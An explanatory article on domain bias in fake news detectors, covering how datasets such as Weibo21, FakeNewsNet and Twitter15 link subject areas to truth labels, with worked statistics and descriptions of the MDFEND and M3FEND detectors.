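# Domain bias in fake news detectors: how classifiers learn to link a news domain with a truth label

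## Fake news detectors, news domains and the problem of domain bias

Fake news detectors are programs that classify news items as real or fake. Most of the detectors that researchers build are supervised text classifiers, which are statistical models fitted to items that people have labelled. The items come from many subject areas, such as politics, health, finance and disasters, which researchers call domains. In training collections, fake items are often common in some domains and rare in others. A detector trained on such a collection tends to make different mistakes in different domains. For instance, it may flag real disaster reports as fake but miss fake finance stories. Researchers call this domain bias. One suspected cause is that the detector has learned to use the domain itself as a clue to the label.

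### How researchers train and test a detector

A text-only detector has access only to an article's wording, not to the event it describes. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) points out that deciding whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text. The detector therefore relies on features of the writing that happen to correlate with the labels.

Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, describe a fairly typical design. A tokeniser cuts the text into words or pieces of words. A text encoder, in their case the pretrained language model BERT, turns the pieces into vectors (lists of numbers), and further layers condense these into one vector for the whole item. A small final network maps that vector to a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the item is fake. During training the program compares the score p with the news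 label y, which is 1 for fake and 0 for real, and computes a loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A fake item adds about 0.1 to the total loss if its score is 0.9, and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1. The program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total over all training items, so a domain with many items affects the weights more than a domain with few. The loss doesn't depend on how the network arrived at a score, so the network can use any feature that brings scores closer to labels, whether or not that feature is related to the truth of the story.

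The user sets a threshold, usually 0.5, and flags every item that scores above it. With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 picks the more probable one, which is the rule in *MANTIS* (October 2026). Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT are still the standard supervised baseline in that study, though its own detector is a large language model trained on labelled news. Large language models can also be prompted to judge news without such training. Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, compared twelve approaches on ten English datasets and found that prompted language models are a useful compromise when the news changes, but fall short of detectors fine-tuned on the same dataset.

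Researchers test a detector on labelled items that they set aside before training. Dell’Oglio and colleagues warn that this creates a false sense of security, because the held-out items usually come from the same distribution as the training items. If most disaster items in the training set are fake, most of those in the held-out set are fake too, so a detector that relies on this pattern scores well.

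Accuracy, the share of items that a detector gets right, can be the same in two domains even when the false positive and false negative rates differ. Suppose the held-out set contains 100 disaster items, 75 of them fake, and 100 finance items, 25 of them fake. Among the disaster items, the detector passes 3 of the 75 fake items as real, a false negative rate of 4%, and flags 5 of the 25 real items as fake, a false positive rate of 20%. Among the finance items, it passes 4 of the 25 fake items (16%) and flags 4 of the 75 real ones (about 5%). It makes eight mistakes in each domain, so its accuracy is 92% in both, but it is nearly four times as likely to flag a real disaster item as a real finance item.

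### What "domain" means

*Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017) uses "domain" to mean a subject area (technology, education, business, sports, politics or entertainment). Work on source credibility uses the word to mean a website. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) covers 300 domains, each a site with its own credibility label. *Characterizing Fake News Targeting Corporations* (2024) equates the domain with the publisher and gives every article the label of the site that carried it.

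Other papers use "domain" even more broadly. Nan and colleagues describe the "event-invariant" features of an earlier detector as "domain-invariant", which makes a single news event a domain. *FineFake* (2024) counts both topics and platforms as domains. Dell'Oglio and colleagues deliberately treat each whole dataset as a domain, because moving between datasets changes the topic, genre, platform, period and labelling rules all at once, much as real use does. They accept that this makes it impossible to tell which of these changes caused a drop in performance.

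Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish between unseen periods, publishers, events, topics and domains. They note that if a collection draws on only a few publishers, a classifier can succeed by telling the publishers apart, without analysing whether the content is true. Someone who mistook those publishers for subject areas would misread the result. Different senses of "domain" can also coincide in one dataset. In the English part of the *MANTIS* data, all the political news comes from the PolitiFact collection and all the entertainment news comes from GossipCop, so a difference between the two could be due to the subject or to how the data was collected.

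Below, "domain" means a subject area unless stated otherwise. Even subject areas overlap. In *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) observe that a news platform files each item under one domain, but a political story about COVID-19 is also a health story. When they trained classifiers to predict the domain from the text, items from different domains overlapped, and those in the catch-all domain "society" overlapped most.

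### Size and fake share in Weibo21

Much of the evidence on domain bias comes from Weibo21, a benchmark of posts from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, divided into nine domains. Nan and colleagues built it by combining posts that the platform had ruled false with separately verified real ones. The counts below come from them, and the percentages by domain come from *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The last digit of these percentages sometimes differs by one from the value calculated from the counts.

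| Domain | Items | Share of all items | Fake items | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 776 | 8.5% | 591 | 76.1% |
| Military | 343 | 3.8% | 222 | 64.7% |
| Politics | 852 | 9.3% | 546 | 64.0% |
| Society | 2,669 | 29.2% | 1,471 | 55.1% |
| Health | 1,000 | 11.0% | 515 | 51.5% |
| Education | 491 | 5.3% | 248 | 50.5% |
| Science | 236 | 2.6% | 93 | 39.4% |
| Entertainment | 1,440 | 15.8% | 440 | 30.5% |
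| Finance | 1,321 | 14.5% | 362 | 27.4% |
| All | 9,128 | 100% | 4,488 | 49.2% |

Taken as a whole the dataset looks balanced, with almost as many fake items as real ones. The imbalances are inside it, and there are two of them. Society has more than eleven times as many items as science, which is size imbalance. Disaster news is 76.1% fake and finance news 27.4%, which is label imbalance across domains. (The text of Li and colleagues describes the 29.2% for society as its share of the fake items. It is the share of all items, and society's share of the fakes is 32.8%.)

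A domain's size barely predicts what share of its news is fake. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.179 between the two in a slightly smaller version of the dataset. With only nine domains, a correlation that weak is hard to distinguish from zero.

Balancing the sizes of domains does not necessarily balance their shares of fake news. Feng and colleagues collected new items for the small domains and removed items from the largest, until the biggest domain had only 1.27 times as many items as the smallest. By their counts, the fake share in the new dataset still ranges from 20% in science to 57% in health. In military news, it fell from about 65% in the old dataset to 24% in the new one. The researchers had followed the original collection procedure, so such a large change suggests that a domain's fake share depends heavily on the particular collection.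 A comparison between the two datasets therefore varies both domain size and fake share. *MANTIS* contains a subset of Weibo21 that is balanced in both respects, with 75 real and 75 fake items from each of the nine domains.

Label imbalance ties the domain to the label. A rule that ignores the text of a Weibo21 item and guesses the more common label in its domain gets 5,695 of the 9,128 items right (62.4%), compared with 50.8% for guessing "real" every time. But it also labels every real disaster report as fake and every fake finance story as real.

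An association like this one is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the detector. A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation instead of evidence about the item itself is a shortcut. Verma found an extreme case in ISOT, a widely used English corpus of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles. A classifier that received only the subject field reached a perfect F1 score of 1 (F1 combines missed fakes and false alarms), because the real articles carry two subject values and the fake articles carry six others. Part of this separation comes from arbitrary naming, since political stories are labelled "politicsNews" if real and "politics" if fake. In Weibo21, the domain is correlated with the truth label but does not determine it.

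Feng and colleagues use "domain-specific shortcut" differently, to mean a pattern that correlates with the label in one domain but fails in others. In a possible example from Zhu and colleagues, a measure of how logical the writing is helps separate fake from real news in science but not in finance. A detector could apply that pattern in a domain where it fails, even if every domain had the same share of fake news.

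### Uneven errors and reliance on the domain

Li and colleagues described the problem of domain bias in a 2023 preprint, which appeared at the data engineering conference ICDE in 2024. They argued that earlier work had improved average performance without examining how errors were distributed across domains. They give the example of a detector that flags a real disaster report as fake, which delays people's response to the danger.

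Their definition is strict. Write h(p) for the detector's verdict on news text p, y for the true label and d for the domain. The detector is unbiased if, for any two domains i and j,

P(h(p) ≠ y | y = 0, d = i) = P(h(p) ≠ y | y = 0, d = j)

and the same equation holds with y = 1. In words, every domain has the same false positive rate and every domain has the same false negative rate. Since no real detector will meet this exactly, they ask for approximate equality, and they sum up the departures from it in two scores called FPED and FNED.

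Existing detectors have very different error rates across domains. Li and colleagues examined four, including M3FEND, which Zhu and colleagues had developed and deployed in an online system that handles millions of news items a day. On Weibo21, M3FEND wrongly labelled 20.6% of the real disaster items as fake, but 5.7% of the real finance items. It wrongly labelled 4.1% of the fake disaster items as real, but 13.7% of the fake finance items. Li and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that the detector has learned from the data and tends to call an item fake when it comes from a domain where most items are fake.

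That reading combines the claim that the detector errs unevenly across domains with the claim that it uses the domain as evidence. The error rates support the first claim, though Weibo21 contains only 185 real disaster items in all and the held-out part contains far fewer. Error rates alone can't settle the second claim, because it is about what causes the mistakes.

The errors lean the way that reliance on the domain would push them, but other causes could have the same effect. With so few real disaster reports to learn from, a detector may simply have a poor model of what one looks like. A detector trained only on disaster news would have the same problem, even with no other domain to compare with. The size of a domain may also matter. Feng and colleagues argue that training on pooled data favours the large domains and leaves the detector's decisions poorly estimated in the small ones.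 But their own results show that size can't fully explain the errors. MMDFND, a detector that uses both text and images, was right on 97.4% of military items and 75.0% of science items, and these are the two smallest domains in Weibo21.

A detector may rely partly on the domain and still perform equally well across domains, because the wording of most test items is clear enough to outweigh the domain's influence. This reliance would then show only on ambiguous items, or after the proportion of fake news in a domain changed.

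Papers also blur the two claims in their definitions. Li and colleagues define bias as unequal error rates, then explain it by spurious correlations between news labels and domain labels. Feng and colleagues, who share two authors with the earlier paper, write that domain bias occurs when models rely on such correlations, which makes the cause part of the definition. Under that definition, anyone who narrows the gaps in error rates seems to have removed the reliance too. It is safer to use "domain bias" only for the uneven errors and to ask for separate evidence of reliance.

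The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Collecting more real disaster reports should help in either case, because it gives the detector more examples to learn from and lowers the proportion of fake news in the domain. Removing domain information from the detector's internal representation is a more drastic step, and the case for it is much weaker if the detector never used the domain as evidence.

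## How datasets come to tie a domain to a label

In Weibo21, 76% of the disaster news is fake. This is an unintended result of ordinary choices about where to find fake items, where to find real ones, how to label them and how to sort them into domains. Most fake news datasets involve similar choices, and each choice can link an item's subject to its truth label.

### Separate sources for fake and real items

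Nan and colleagues gathered Weibo21 from posts dated December 2014 to March 2021. The fake items are posts that the Weibo Community Management Center had ruled to be misinformation. The real items are posts from the same period that had been verified by NewsVerify, a service that finds and checks suspicious news on Weibo. After the team removed near-duplicates by clustering, ten experts independently assigned every item to one of nine domains, which the team had adapted from fact-checking websites, research papers and reports on rumours. If more than eight experts agreed, their choice stood. Otherwise they discussed the item until they agreed.

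A domain's fake share therefore depends on how many items each of two separate sources supplied. The Center's rulings supplied 591 fake disaster items, and NewsVerify supplied 185 true ones. If NewsVerify had covered twice as many true disaster reports, the fake share would have been about 61% instead of 76%, with no change in the amount of fake disaster news.

Because domains overlap, a domain's fake share also depends on how the experts sorted the items. If they had put political stories about COVID-19 under health, the fake shares of both politics and health would have changed. Nan and colleagues do not report whether the experts could see an item's truth label while choosing its domain.

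Earlier Weibo datasets also took their fake and real items from separate sources, but the source of the real items varied. According to *MCFEND* (2024), one early dataset took its fake posts from the same Center and counted ordinary posts as real unless they had been ruled fake. The dataset in *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) used real posts verified by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Ordinary posts and agency-verified news presumably cover different subjects, so choosing one or the other changes the proportion of fake items in every domain.

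### What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers don't pick stories at random. GossipCop, for example, rated celebrity stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), but almost 90% of its stories scored below 5, mainly because the site existed to expose fakes. For the entertainment news in *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) used these low-scoring stories as the fake items but needed another source of real ones, so they crawled the entertainment site E! Online and counted everything on it as true.

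The entertainment half of FakeNewsNet has 5,323 fake articles and 16,817 real ones. Adding real articles from E! Online lowered the fake share from about 90% to 24%. Neither percentage estimates how much entertainment news is false, because the first depends on GossipCop's editorial purpose and the second on how many E! Online pages the crawler saved. The political half took both its fake and real articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 41% of them are fake.

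Verhoeven and colleagues surveyed existing misinformation datasets and found that compilers commonly add real items from a few mainstream publishers. They do this because fact-checkers concentrate on falsehoods they can verify, which leaves too few real items. Datasets that start from fact-checks or user reports also favour popular and obvious misinformation and tend to leave out opinion and speculation. Some subjects are easier to check than others, so this selection probably affects some domains more than others.

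The selection also affects the wording. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) fitted a simple word-weighting model (logistic regression) to FakeNewsNet headlines. The words most strongly associated with unreliable news were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelt "jennifer", while those associated with reliable news included "season", "2018" and "awards". The model was right about 78% of the time, and a BERT model that also used the article text reached only 81%. About three-quarters of FakeNewsNet is real, so labelling every article real would score almost as well, which makes the word lists more informative than the scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact-checkers' selection, because most of the unreliable articles have clickbait headlines about celebrities.

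### Labels assigned by event or publisher

Checking every item individually takes a lot of work, so dataset compilers often apply one verdict to many items. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish labels for single claims, whole articles and publishers. Broader labels take less work but are less accurate, since an unreliable publisher also prints true stories. Some datasets mix these levels. FakeNewsNet's entertainment half uses individual ratings for its fake stories but labels everything from E! Online as real. Because E! Online covers entertainment, this one decision about a publisher gave most of the dataset's entertainment stories the label "real".

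Labelling by event has a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) examines three collections of tweets that were standard at the time: Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. The compilers of Twitter15 and Twitter16 fact-checked a news event, searched for tweets containing its keywords and gave all of them the event's label. PHEME's compilers labelled each post separately. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled "true", and 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". A detector trained on some of these posts can label others by the name alone.

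Wu and Hooi identified two further causes of spurious correlation. The compilers of Twitter15 and Twitter16 merged tweets from several older collections to balance the labels, and every Twitter16 tweet from one of those collections is labelled "true". Labelling whole events also produced mistakes. Twitter15 labels a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photograph of the MH17 air crash "false" because a different, fabricated photograph of the crash had failed a fact-check.

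Wu and Hooi ran eight detectors under two conditions to measure how much these ties inflated test scores. In one, they split the posts at random, so posts about the same event could appear in both the training and test sets. In the other, they put all posts about an event in the same set. The table gives the range of accuracy across the detectors, averaged over 20 runs. Random guessing would score about 25%, since there are four labels of roughly equal frequency.

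| Collection | Posts | Events | Accuracy, events mixed | Accuracy, events separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME (sampled) | 973 | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

The drop is smaller in PHEME, which is consistent with event-level labels making the problem worse. But PHEME is a poor comparison, because five events supply 96% of its posts and a detector has very few events to learn from. Separating events also makes the task harder because the test posts contain new vocabulary and new kinds of story, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to spurious correlation. Still, the scores are close to guessing, which suggests the detectors have little general ability to spot rumours.

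A domain consists of much narrower events. If someone compiling a dataset takes hundreds of posts from two or three disasters that attracted false rumours, the whole disaster domain will look mostly fake. Removing near-duplicates, as Nan and colleagues did, reduces this effect, but differently worded posts about the same event can remain.

Zhou and colleagues studied the same problem with publishers, using the 2018 edition of NELA, a large archive of news articles each labelled with its publisher's reliability rating. They trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on the headlines and text of equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles. With a random split, it labelled 96.9% of the held-out articles correctly. When the held-out articles came only from publishers absent from training, average accuracy fell to 80.4% and varied widely with the choice of publishers (a standard deviation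 of 11.9 points over five runs).

They then shuffled the ratings among the publishers, so that a label carried no information about reliability, and went back to the random split. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%, which it could do only by recognising publishers and remembering their arbitrary labels. Memorising publishers is therefore enough for a near-perfect score. When the ratings were genuine, though, RoBERTa's 80.4% on new publishers suggests that it also learned something that applies beyond the publishers it was trained on.

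These experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and some later dataset builders have taken precautions. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, built a benchmark from the NELA archives with new ratings for 488 publishers, and masked each article's mentions of its own publisher.

### Merging collections with different fake shares

Researchers who want data from several domains often combine existing collections. Zhu and colleagues built a three-domain English dataset by combining GossipCop and PolitiFact, both from FakeNewsNet, with a set of COVID-19 items.

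| Domain | Real | Fake | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | 16,804 | 5,067 | 23.2% |
| PolitiFact | 447 | 379 | 45.9% |
| COVID | 4,750 | 1,317 | 21.7% |
| All | 22,001 | 6,763 | 23.5% |

Each domain here is also a collection with its own sources and labelling rules. Political news has twice the fake share of celebrity news, mostly because of the decision to supplement GossipCop with stories from E! Online. The COVID items come from a multilingual repository that Li, Shu and colleagues (2020) describe in *MM-COVID*. Across six languages, the repository has 3,981 fake items and 7,192 trustworthy ones, so 36% of it is fake, compared with 22% of the part in the merged dataset. The domain's fake share therefore depends on which part of the repository is used.

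Merging datasets to correct an imbalance can also create a correlation between source and label. *Integrating Pattern- and Fact-based Fake News Detection via Model Preference Learning* (2021) started with fact-checking data containing 1,047 real items and 8,992 fake ones. It added PHEME, with 5,090 real posts and 638 fake ones, which reduced the fake share from 90% to 61%. But PHEME supplied 83% of the real items in the merged data. Before the final clean-up, a rule that called everything from PHEME real and everything else fake would have been right for 89% of the items. Since PHEME covers only a handful of news events, a post's subject is a good clue to which collection it came from.

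Fake news datasets differ in subject matter even when they aren't presented as separate domains. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) used a BERT model trained on news categories to sort the articles in four English datasets by subject. Politics dominates ISOT, NELA (2019 edition) and a dataset from Kaggle, while entertainment dominates FakeNewsNet. They also matched each article in the three smaller datasets with the most similar article in NELA, and found that the similarity varied substantially between datasets.

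By their counts, 49% of the Kaggle articles and 52% of the ISOT articles are fake, compared with 25% in FakeNewsNet. If the three were pooled, about half of the political news and a quarter of the entertainment news would be fake. The pool would also link publisher to label, because all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters and its fake ones from many other outlets. Kishi and colleagues concluded that detectors trained on ISOT mainly learn to tell news sources apart, since these detectors score almost perfectly on ISOT and badly elsewhere.

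### Estimating the correlation before training

A researcher can calculate how closely domain and label are linked without building a detector. One way is to guess the more common label in each domain, then compare the accuracy with that of guessing the more common label overall for every item. On Weibo21, guessing by domain is right 62.4% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the single guess.

Another way is to calculate the mutual information, which is the average amount by which knowing the domain reduces uncertainty about the label. If a share p of the items is fake, the uncertainty in bits is

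H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when half the items are fake and 0 when all of them have the same label. For disaster news, p is 591/776, or 0.762, and H is 0.299 + 0.493 = 0.792 bits. The same calculation for each domain, using the published counts, gives these results:

| Domain | More common label | Correct guesses | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Fake | 591 of 776 | 0.792 |
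| Military | Fake | 222 of 343 | 0.937 |
| Politics | Fake | 546 of 852 | 0.942 |
| Society | Fake | 1,471 of 2,669 | 0.992 |
| Health | Fake | 515 of 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Education | Fake | 248 of 491 | 1.000 |
| Science | Real | 143 of 236 | 0.967 |
| Entertainment | Real | 1,000 of 1,440 | 0.888 |
| Finance | Real | 959 of 1,321 | 0.847 |
| All | | 5,695 of 9,128 | 0.932 (weighted average) |

Without the domain, the uncertainty about the label is 0.9998 bits, because 49.2% of all items are fake. Knowing the domain lowers it to 0.932 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.07 bits. That is far more than chance would produce in a dataset of this size (about 0.0006 bits), but it removes only 7% of the uncertainty. In ISOT, where the subject field fully determines the label, the mutual information is almost 1 bit. Weibo21's domains are therefore weak evidence on average. Most of the information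 comes from disaster, finance and entertainment, and the education and health domains are practically useless for predicting the label.

Both measures can understate the link between domain and label, as the merged English dataset shows. Real items are the majority in all three of its domains, so guessing each domain's majority label gives the same 76.5% accuracy as always guessing "real". The mutual information is only about 0.005 bits because PolitiFact, the one domain with a very different fake share, supplies just 3% of the items. A detector could still learn to treat political news as twice as likely to be fake as celebrity news. Checking each domain's fake share alongside any summary figure is therefore safer.

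Many datasets have no domain labels, but common words can stand in for them. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) assembled 75 datasets and tested whether common words predicted the label in those with suitable text and labels. They trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding words like "the", and compared it with random guessing in proportion to the labels. Twelve datasets failed, including ISOT, Twitter15, Twitter16 and TruthSeeker2023, because a few common words predicted the label unrealistically well. In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled "false", and only those that mention Trump have more varied labels.

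Thibault and colleagues ran a similar test using only the date of each item. ISOT, Twitter15 and Twitter16 also failed this test, which suggests that their fake and real items come from different periods and so from different news events. A failed test doesn't identify the cause, since a frequent word may reflect a domain, an event or a publisher's habits. But the test takes little effort, and researchers can use it to spot a problem before they report a high score.

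### Artefact or fact about the world

Some domains may attract more false news than others. Rumours spread after disasters, for example, so a correlation between domain and label could reflect a real difference. To find out, a researcher would need to sample news in the same way across all domains and check every item to the same standard. Shu and colleagues describe a small collection called BuzzFeedNews that comes close to this. It contains everything that nine news agencies posted on Facebook over seven days near the 2016 US election, and five journalists checked each post claim by claim. But a week of news from nine agencies is far too little to compare disasters with finance, and the larger collections described above don't sample in this way.

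Much of the correlation between domain and label in existing datasets is probably an artefact of how people built them. Entertainment's fall from 90% fake to 24% is evidence of this. The NELA archive is further evidence, because its proportion of unreliable news seems to depend on which publishers it includes. By Kishi and colleagues' counts, unreliable publishers produced 22% of the usable articles in the 2019 edition and 52% in the 2020 edition, under the same labelling policy. The archive had grown from 261 sources to 519, which is a likelier explanation for the increase than a sudden doubling in the proportion of unreliable news.

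Even a correlation that reflects the world can change quickly. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) looked at Weibo items that mention particular people, companies and places. Of the items naming Donald Trump, 97% were real between 2010 and 2017, but only 33% were real in 2018. A detector trained on the earlier items could learn to treat Trump's name as a sign of real news. If it relied on the name, it would be wrong about most of the 2018 items that mention him.

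The early figure is based on only 29 items, one of them fake, and the later one on 144. The fake share also fell for names with more items. Posts about Hong Kong went from 73% fake (of 212) to 27% (of 59), and posts about Nanjing from 69% (of 158) to 8% (of 51). Over the same period, the fake share of the whole dataset fell only from 25% to 20%. The researchers picked these names as illustrations, so they don't show how much the fake share changes for a typical name.

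The counts don't show how much of the change came from what people posted about Trump and how much from what Weibo's adjudicators ruled on. Either change has the same effect on a detector trained on the older items. Whole domains may be steadier than single names because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out, but Nan and colleagues did not publish the yearly counts by domain needed to check this for Weibo21.

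## How a classifier learns to use the domain as evidence

A detector can learn to use the domain even if its design has no flaws. Training adjusts the detector to bring its scores closer to the labels. If 76% of the disaster items in the training collection are fake, taking the domain into account helps do this, as long as the detector has some way to recognise disaster news.

### The domain's share of the best possible score

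If a detector is given an item's text x and domain d, and how often each combination occurs among the collection's fake and real items, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of the probability that the item is fake. The rule is easiest to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "fake" to the probability of "real". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, positive values favour "fake" and negative values favour "real".

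log [P(fake | x, d) / P(real | x, d)] = log [P(fake | d) / P(real | d)] + log [P(x | fake, d) / P(x | real, d)]

The first term on the right, the domain's prior, depends only on the domain's share of fake items, so it is the same for every item in the domain. The second term, the text evidence or log-likelihood ratio, measures how much more often such a text occurs among the domain's fake items than among its real ones.

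In Weibo21, the prior for disaster is log(591/185) = +1.16, and for finance it is log(362/959) = −0.97. The table shows how these priors affect the classification of two hypothetical texts. One carries no evidence either way, and the other is twice as common among the domain's fake items as among its real ones.

| Domain | Prior log-odds | Best score, no text evidence | Best score, text twice as common among fakes |
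|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | +1.16 | 76% | 86% |
| Military | +0.61 | 65% | 79% |
| Politics | +0.58 | 64% | 78% |
| Society | +0.21 | 55% | 71% |
| Health | +0.06 | 52% | 68% |
| Education | +0.02 | 51% | 67% |
| Science | −0.43 | 39% | 57% |
| Entertainment | −0.82 | 31% | 47% |
| Finance | −0.97 | 27% | 43% |

With the usual threshold of 50%, the detector flags the mildly suspicious text in seven domains and passes it in entertainment and finance. It flags a disaster item unless the wording is at least 3.2 times as typical of real disaster news as of fake. It flags a finance item only if the wording is more than 2.6 times as typical of fake finance news as of real.

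The text evidence also depends on the domain, because the same wording can mean different things in different subjects. Zhu and colleagues found that the publishers of fake political items in Weibo21 express more disgust, while those of fake health items express more anger. Using the domain would therefore help a detector even if every domain had the same share of fake items. But the loss depends only on the final score, so a network that uses the domain to interpret angry wording correctly can also use it to add 1.16 to the score of every disaster item.

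### How training puts the prior into the weights

Take a group of items that a network can't tell apart, so that all of them get the same score p, and let q be the share of them that are fake. Their average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p = q. For disaster items with no other clue, the best score is therefore 0.76. It gives an average loss of 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a noncommittal 0.5.

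The network learns to use the domain as evidence through many small corrections. For each item, training pushes the log-odds that the item is fake up or down in proportion to the difference between label and score. At the start all scores are near 0.5, so a fake item pushes the log-odds up by about half a unit and a real item pushes them down by the same amount. In one pass through all of Weibo21, a weight that responds to disaster vocabulary gets 591 pushes up and 185 down, so it rises. In a logistic regression with one such weight per domain, the pushes cancel out only when the average score in each domain equals the share of its items that are fake.

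Training updates to the domain weight shrink as the classifier's scores approach the labels. If other features already separate the fake disaster items from the real ones, little error remains for the domain weight to correct. How much a trained detector relies on the domain prior therefore depends on how good its text evidence is and which features it learns first.

Verma similarly argues that a network will use a publisher's house style if the style predicts the label and is easier to extract than content that bears on whether the article is true. The same holds for wording typical of a topic.

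Zhu and colleagues trained a TextCNN, a small network that detects short word patterns, on disaster news alone. Its F1 score, calculated separately for fake and real items and then averaged, was 0.44. Calling every disaster item fake would score about 0.43, so the network seems to have learned little beyond the prior. The failure isn't inevitable, since Nan and colleagues got 0.83 from a TextCNN trained on the same domain. But it shows that uneven errors can arise even when the training data contains only one domain, because a detector that flags everything has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero.

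### Recognising the domain from the wording

Most detectors receive no domain label, but they can infer the domain when an article's vocabulary reveals its subject. Nan and colleagues list "navy" and "army" among the most common words in military news, and "students", "university" and "teacher" among the most common in education news.

For a text-only detector, the domain's prior becomes part of the text evidence. Disaster items make up 13.2% of the fake items in Weibo21 and 4.0% of the real ones. Wording that shows only that an item is about a disaster is therefore 3.3 times as common among fakes, which adds 1.19 to the log-odds. Adding the prior for the whole dataset, −0.03, gives 1.16, the same log-odds as the disaster domain's prior.

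A classifier can often identify a news item's domain from its wording. In *FuDFEND*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to assign each text to one of the nine Weibo21 domains, using 70% of the items for training and the rest for validation. It reached an accuracy of about 82%, compared with 29% for always answering "society", the largest domain. The 82% may be slightly optimistic because they used the same validation items to choose the best round of training.

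Zhu and colleagues called the accuracy of their domain classifiers unsatisfying. They added that a detector trained only to spot fake news would separate the domains even less well, because it isn't trained to identify them. An accuracy of 82% is poor for labelling domains but enough for a shortcut, because the detector only has to separate subjects that are mostly fake from subjects that are mostly real. Mistaking a military story for a political one hardly matters, because the two domains have almost the same share of fake news.

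When an item's wording fits several domains, the best prior estimate of its chance of being fake is an average of those domains' fake rates, weighted by how likely the item is to belong to each. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a report that Donald Trump nearly fainted during a speech, which includes a question about COVID-19. It is labelled "politics", but their detector rated its similarity to politics at 0.33, to health at 0.21, to society at 0.16 and to finance at 0.12, with the rest spread over the other five domains. If these scores were probabilities, the item's prior chance of being fake would be 52%, compared with 64% for politics alone. Overlap between domains weakens the prior's effect on mixed items but barely changes it for items that clearly fit one domain, such as a typical earthquake report.

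So the text usually gives away the domain, though a particular detector may not use it.

### Domain labels as an input: MDFEND

Some detectors receive the domain directly. Their designers want the benefit described above, that of reading the same wording differently in different subjects. MDFEND, the detector that Nan and colleagues published together with Weibo21, does this in five steps:

1. BERT turns the item into a series of word vectors, and a small attention network condenses them into one sentence vector.
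2. The program looks up a domain vector for the item's label. Each of the nine domains has its own, and training adjusts it along with the other weights.
3. Several "expert" networks, each a TextCNN, read the word vectors. Each expert produces its own summary of the item, rᵢ.
4. A "domain gate" takes the domain vector and sentence vector, joined end to end, and gives each expert a weight aᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
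5. The program adds up the weighted summaries, v = Σ aᵢrᵢ, and a final network turns v into the probability that the item is fake.

The domain label affects the verdict only through the gate's weights, but these can encode the domain's prior as well as select the most suitable experts for each subject. Suppose a simplified model has two experts and a final layer that adds up their contributions to the log-odds. Each expert contributes a constant on top of its real evidence, +2 for one and −2 for the other, whatever the text. Weights of 0.79 and 0.21 for disaster items then add 1.16 to the log-odds of each item, while weights of 0.26 and 0.74 for finance items subtract 0.96. These shifts almost exactly match the Weibo21 priors, and a gate that produces them lowers the training loss.

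This shows only what the design permits. Testing whether a trained MDFEND works this way would require changing the domain label while keeping the text fixed, then measuring how much the score changes.

### A memory of past news: M3FEND

M3FEND, the detector by Zhu and colleagues, is based on the observation that a single domain label is incomplete. It describes each item by its meaning, emotion and writing style. Separate networks process these three kinds of features, and another component multiplies them together in several mixtures. One mixture might rely mainly on emotion, for example, and another on meaning and style. The domain then determines how much each mixture counts.

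M3FEND keeps two memories. One holds a learned vector for each domain, which only that domain's training items can change. The other holds a summary of past news. Before training, a clustering algorithm sorts each domain's items into groups of similar stories, and this memory stores the centre of each group.

The program compares each new item with the groups in every domain. Before turning the similarities into weights, it divides them by 0.01, which magnifies the differences between them so much that in practice only the best-matching group in each domain counts. It then compares the item with these nine best matches, which gives nine similarities that add up to 1, like those for the Trump story.

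The program blends the nine domain vectors according to the similarities and joins the result to the vector for the item's official domain. A small network, the "domain adapter", turns this pair into weights for the mixtures. A final network uses the weighted sum to estimate the probability that the item is fake. During training, the program updates the memory by moving the matching groups in the item's official domain up to 5% of the way towards the new item.

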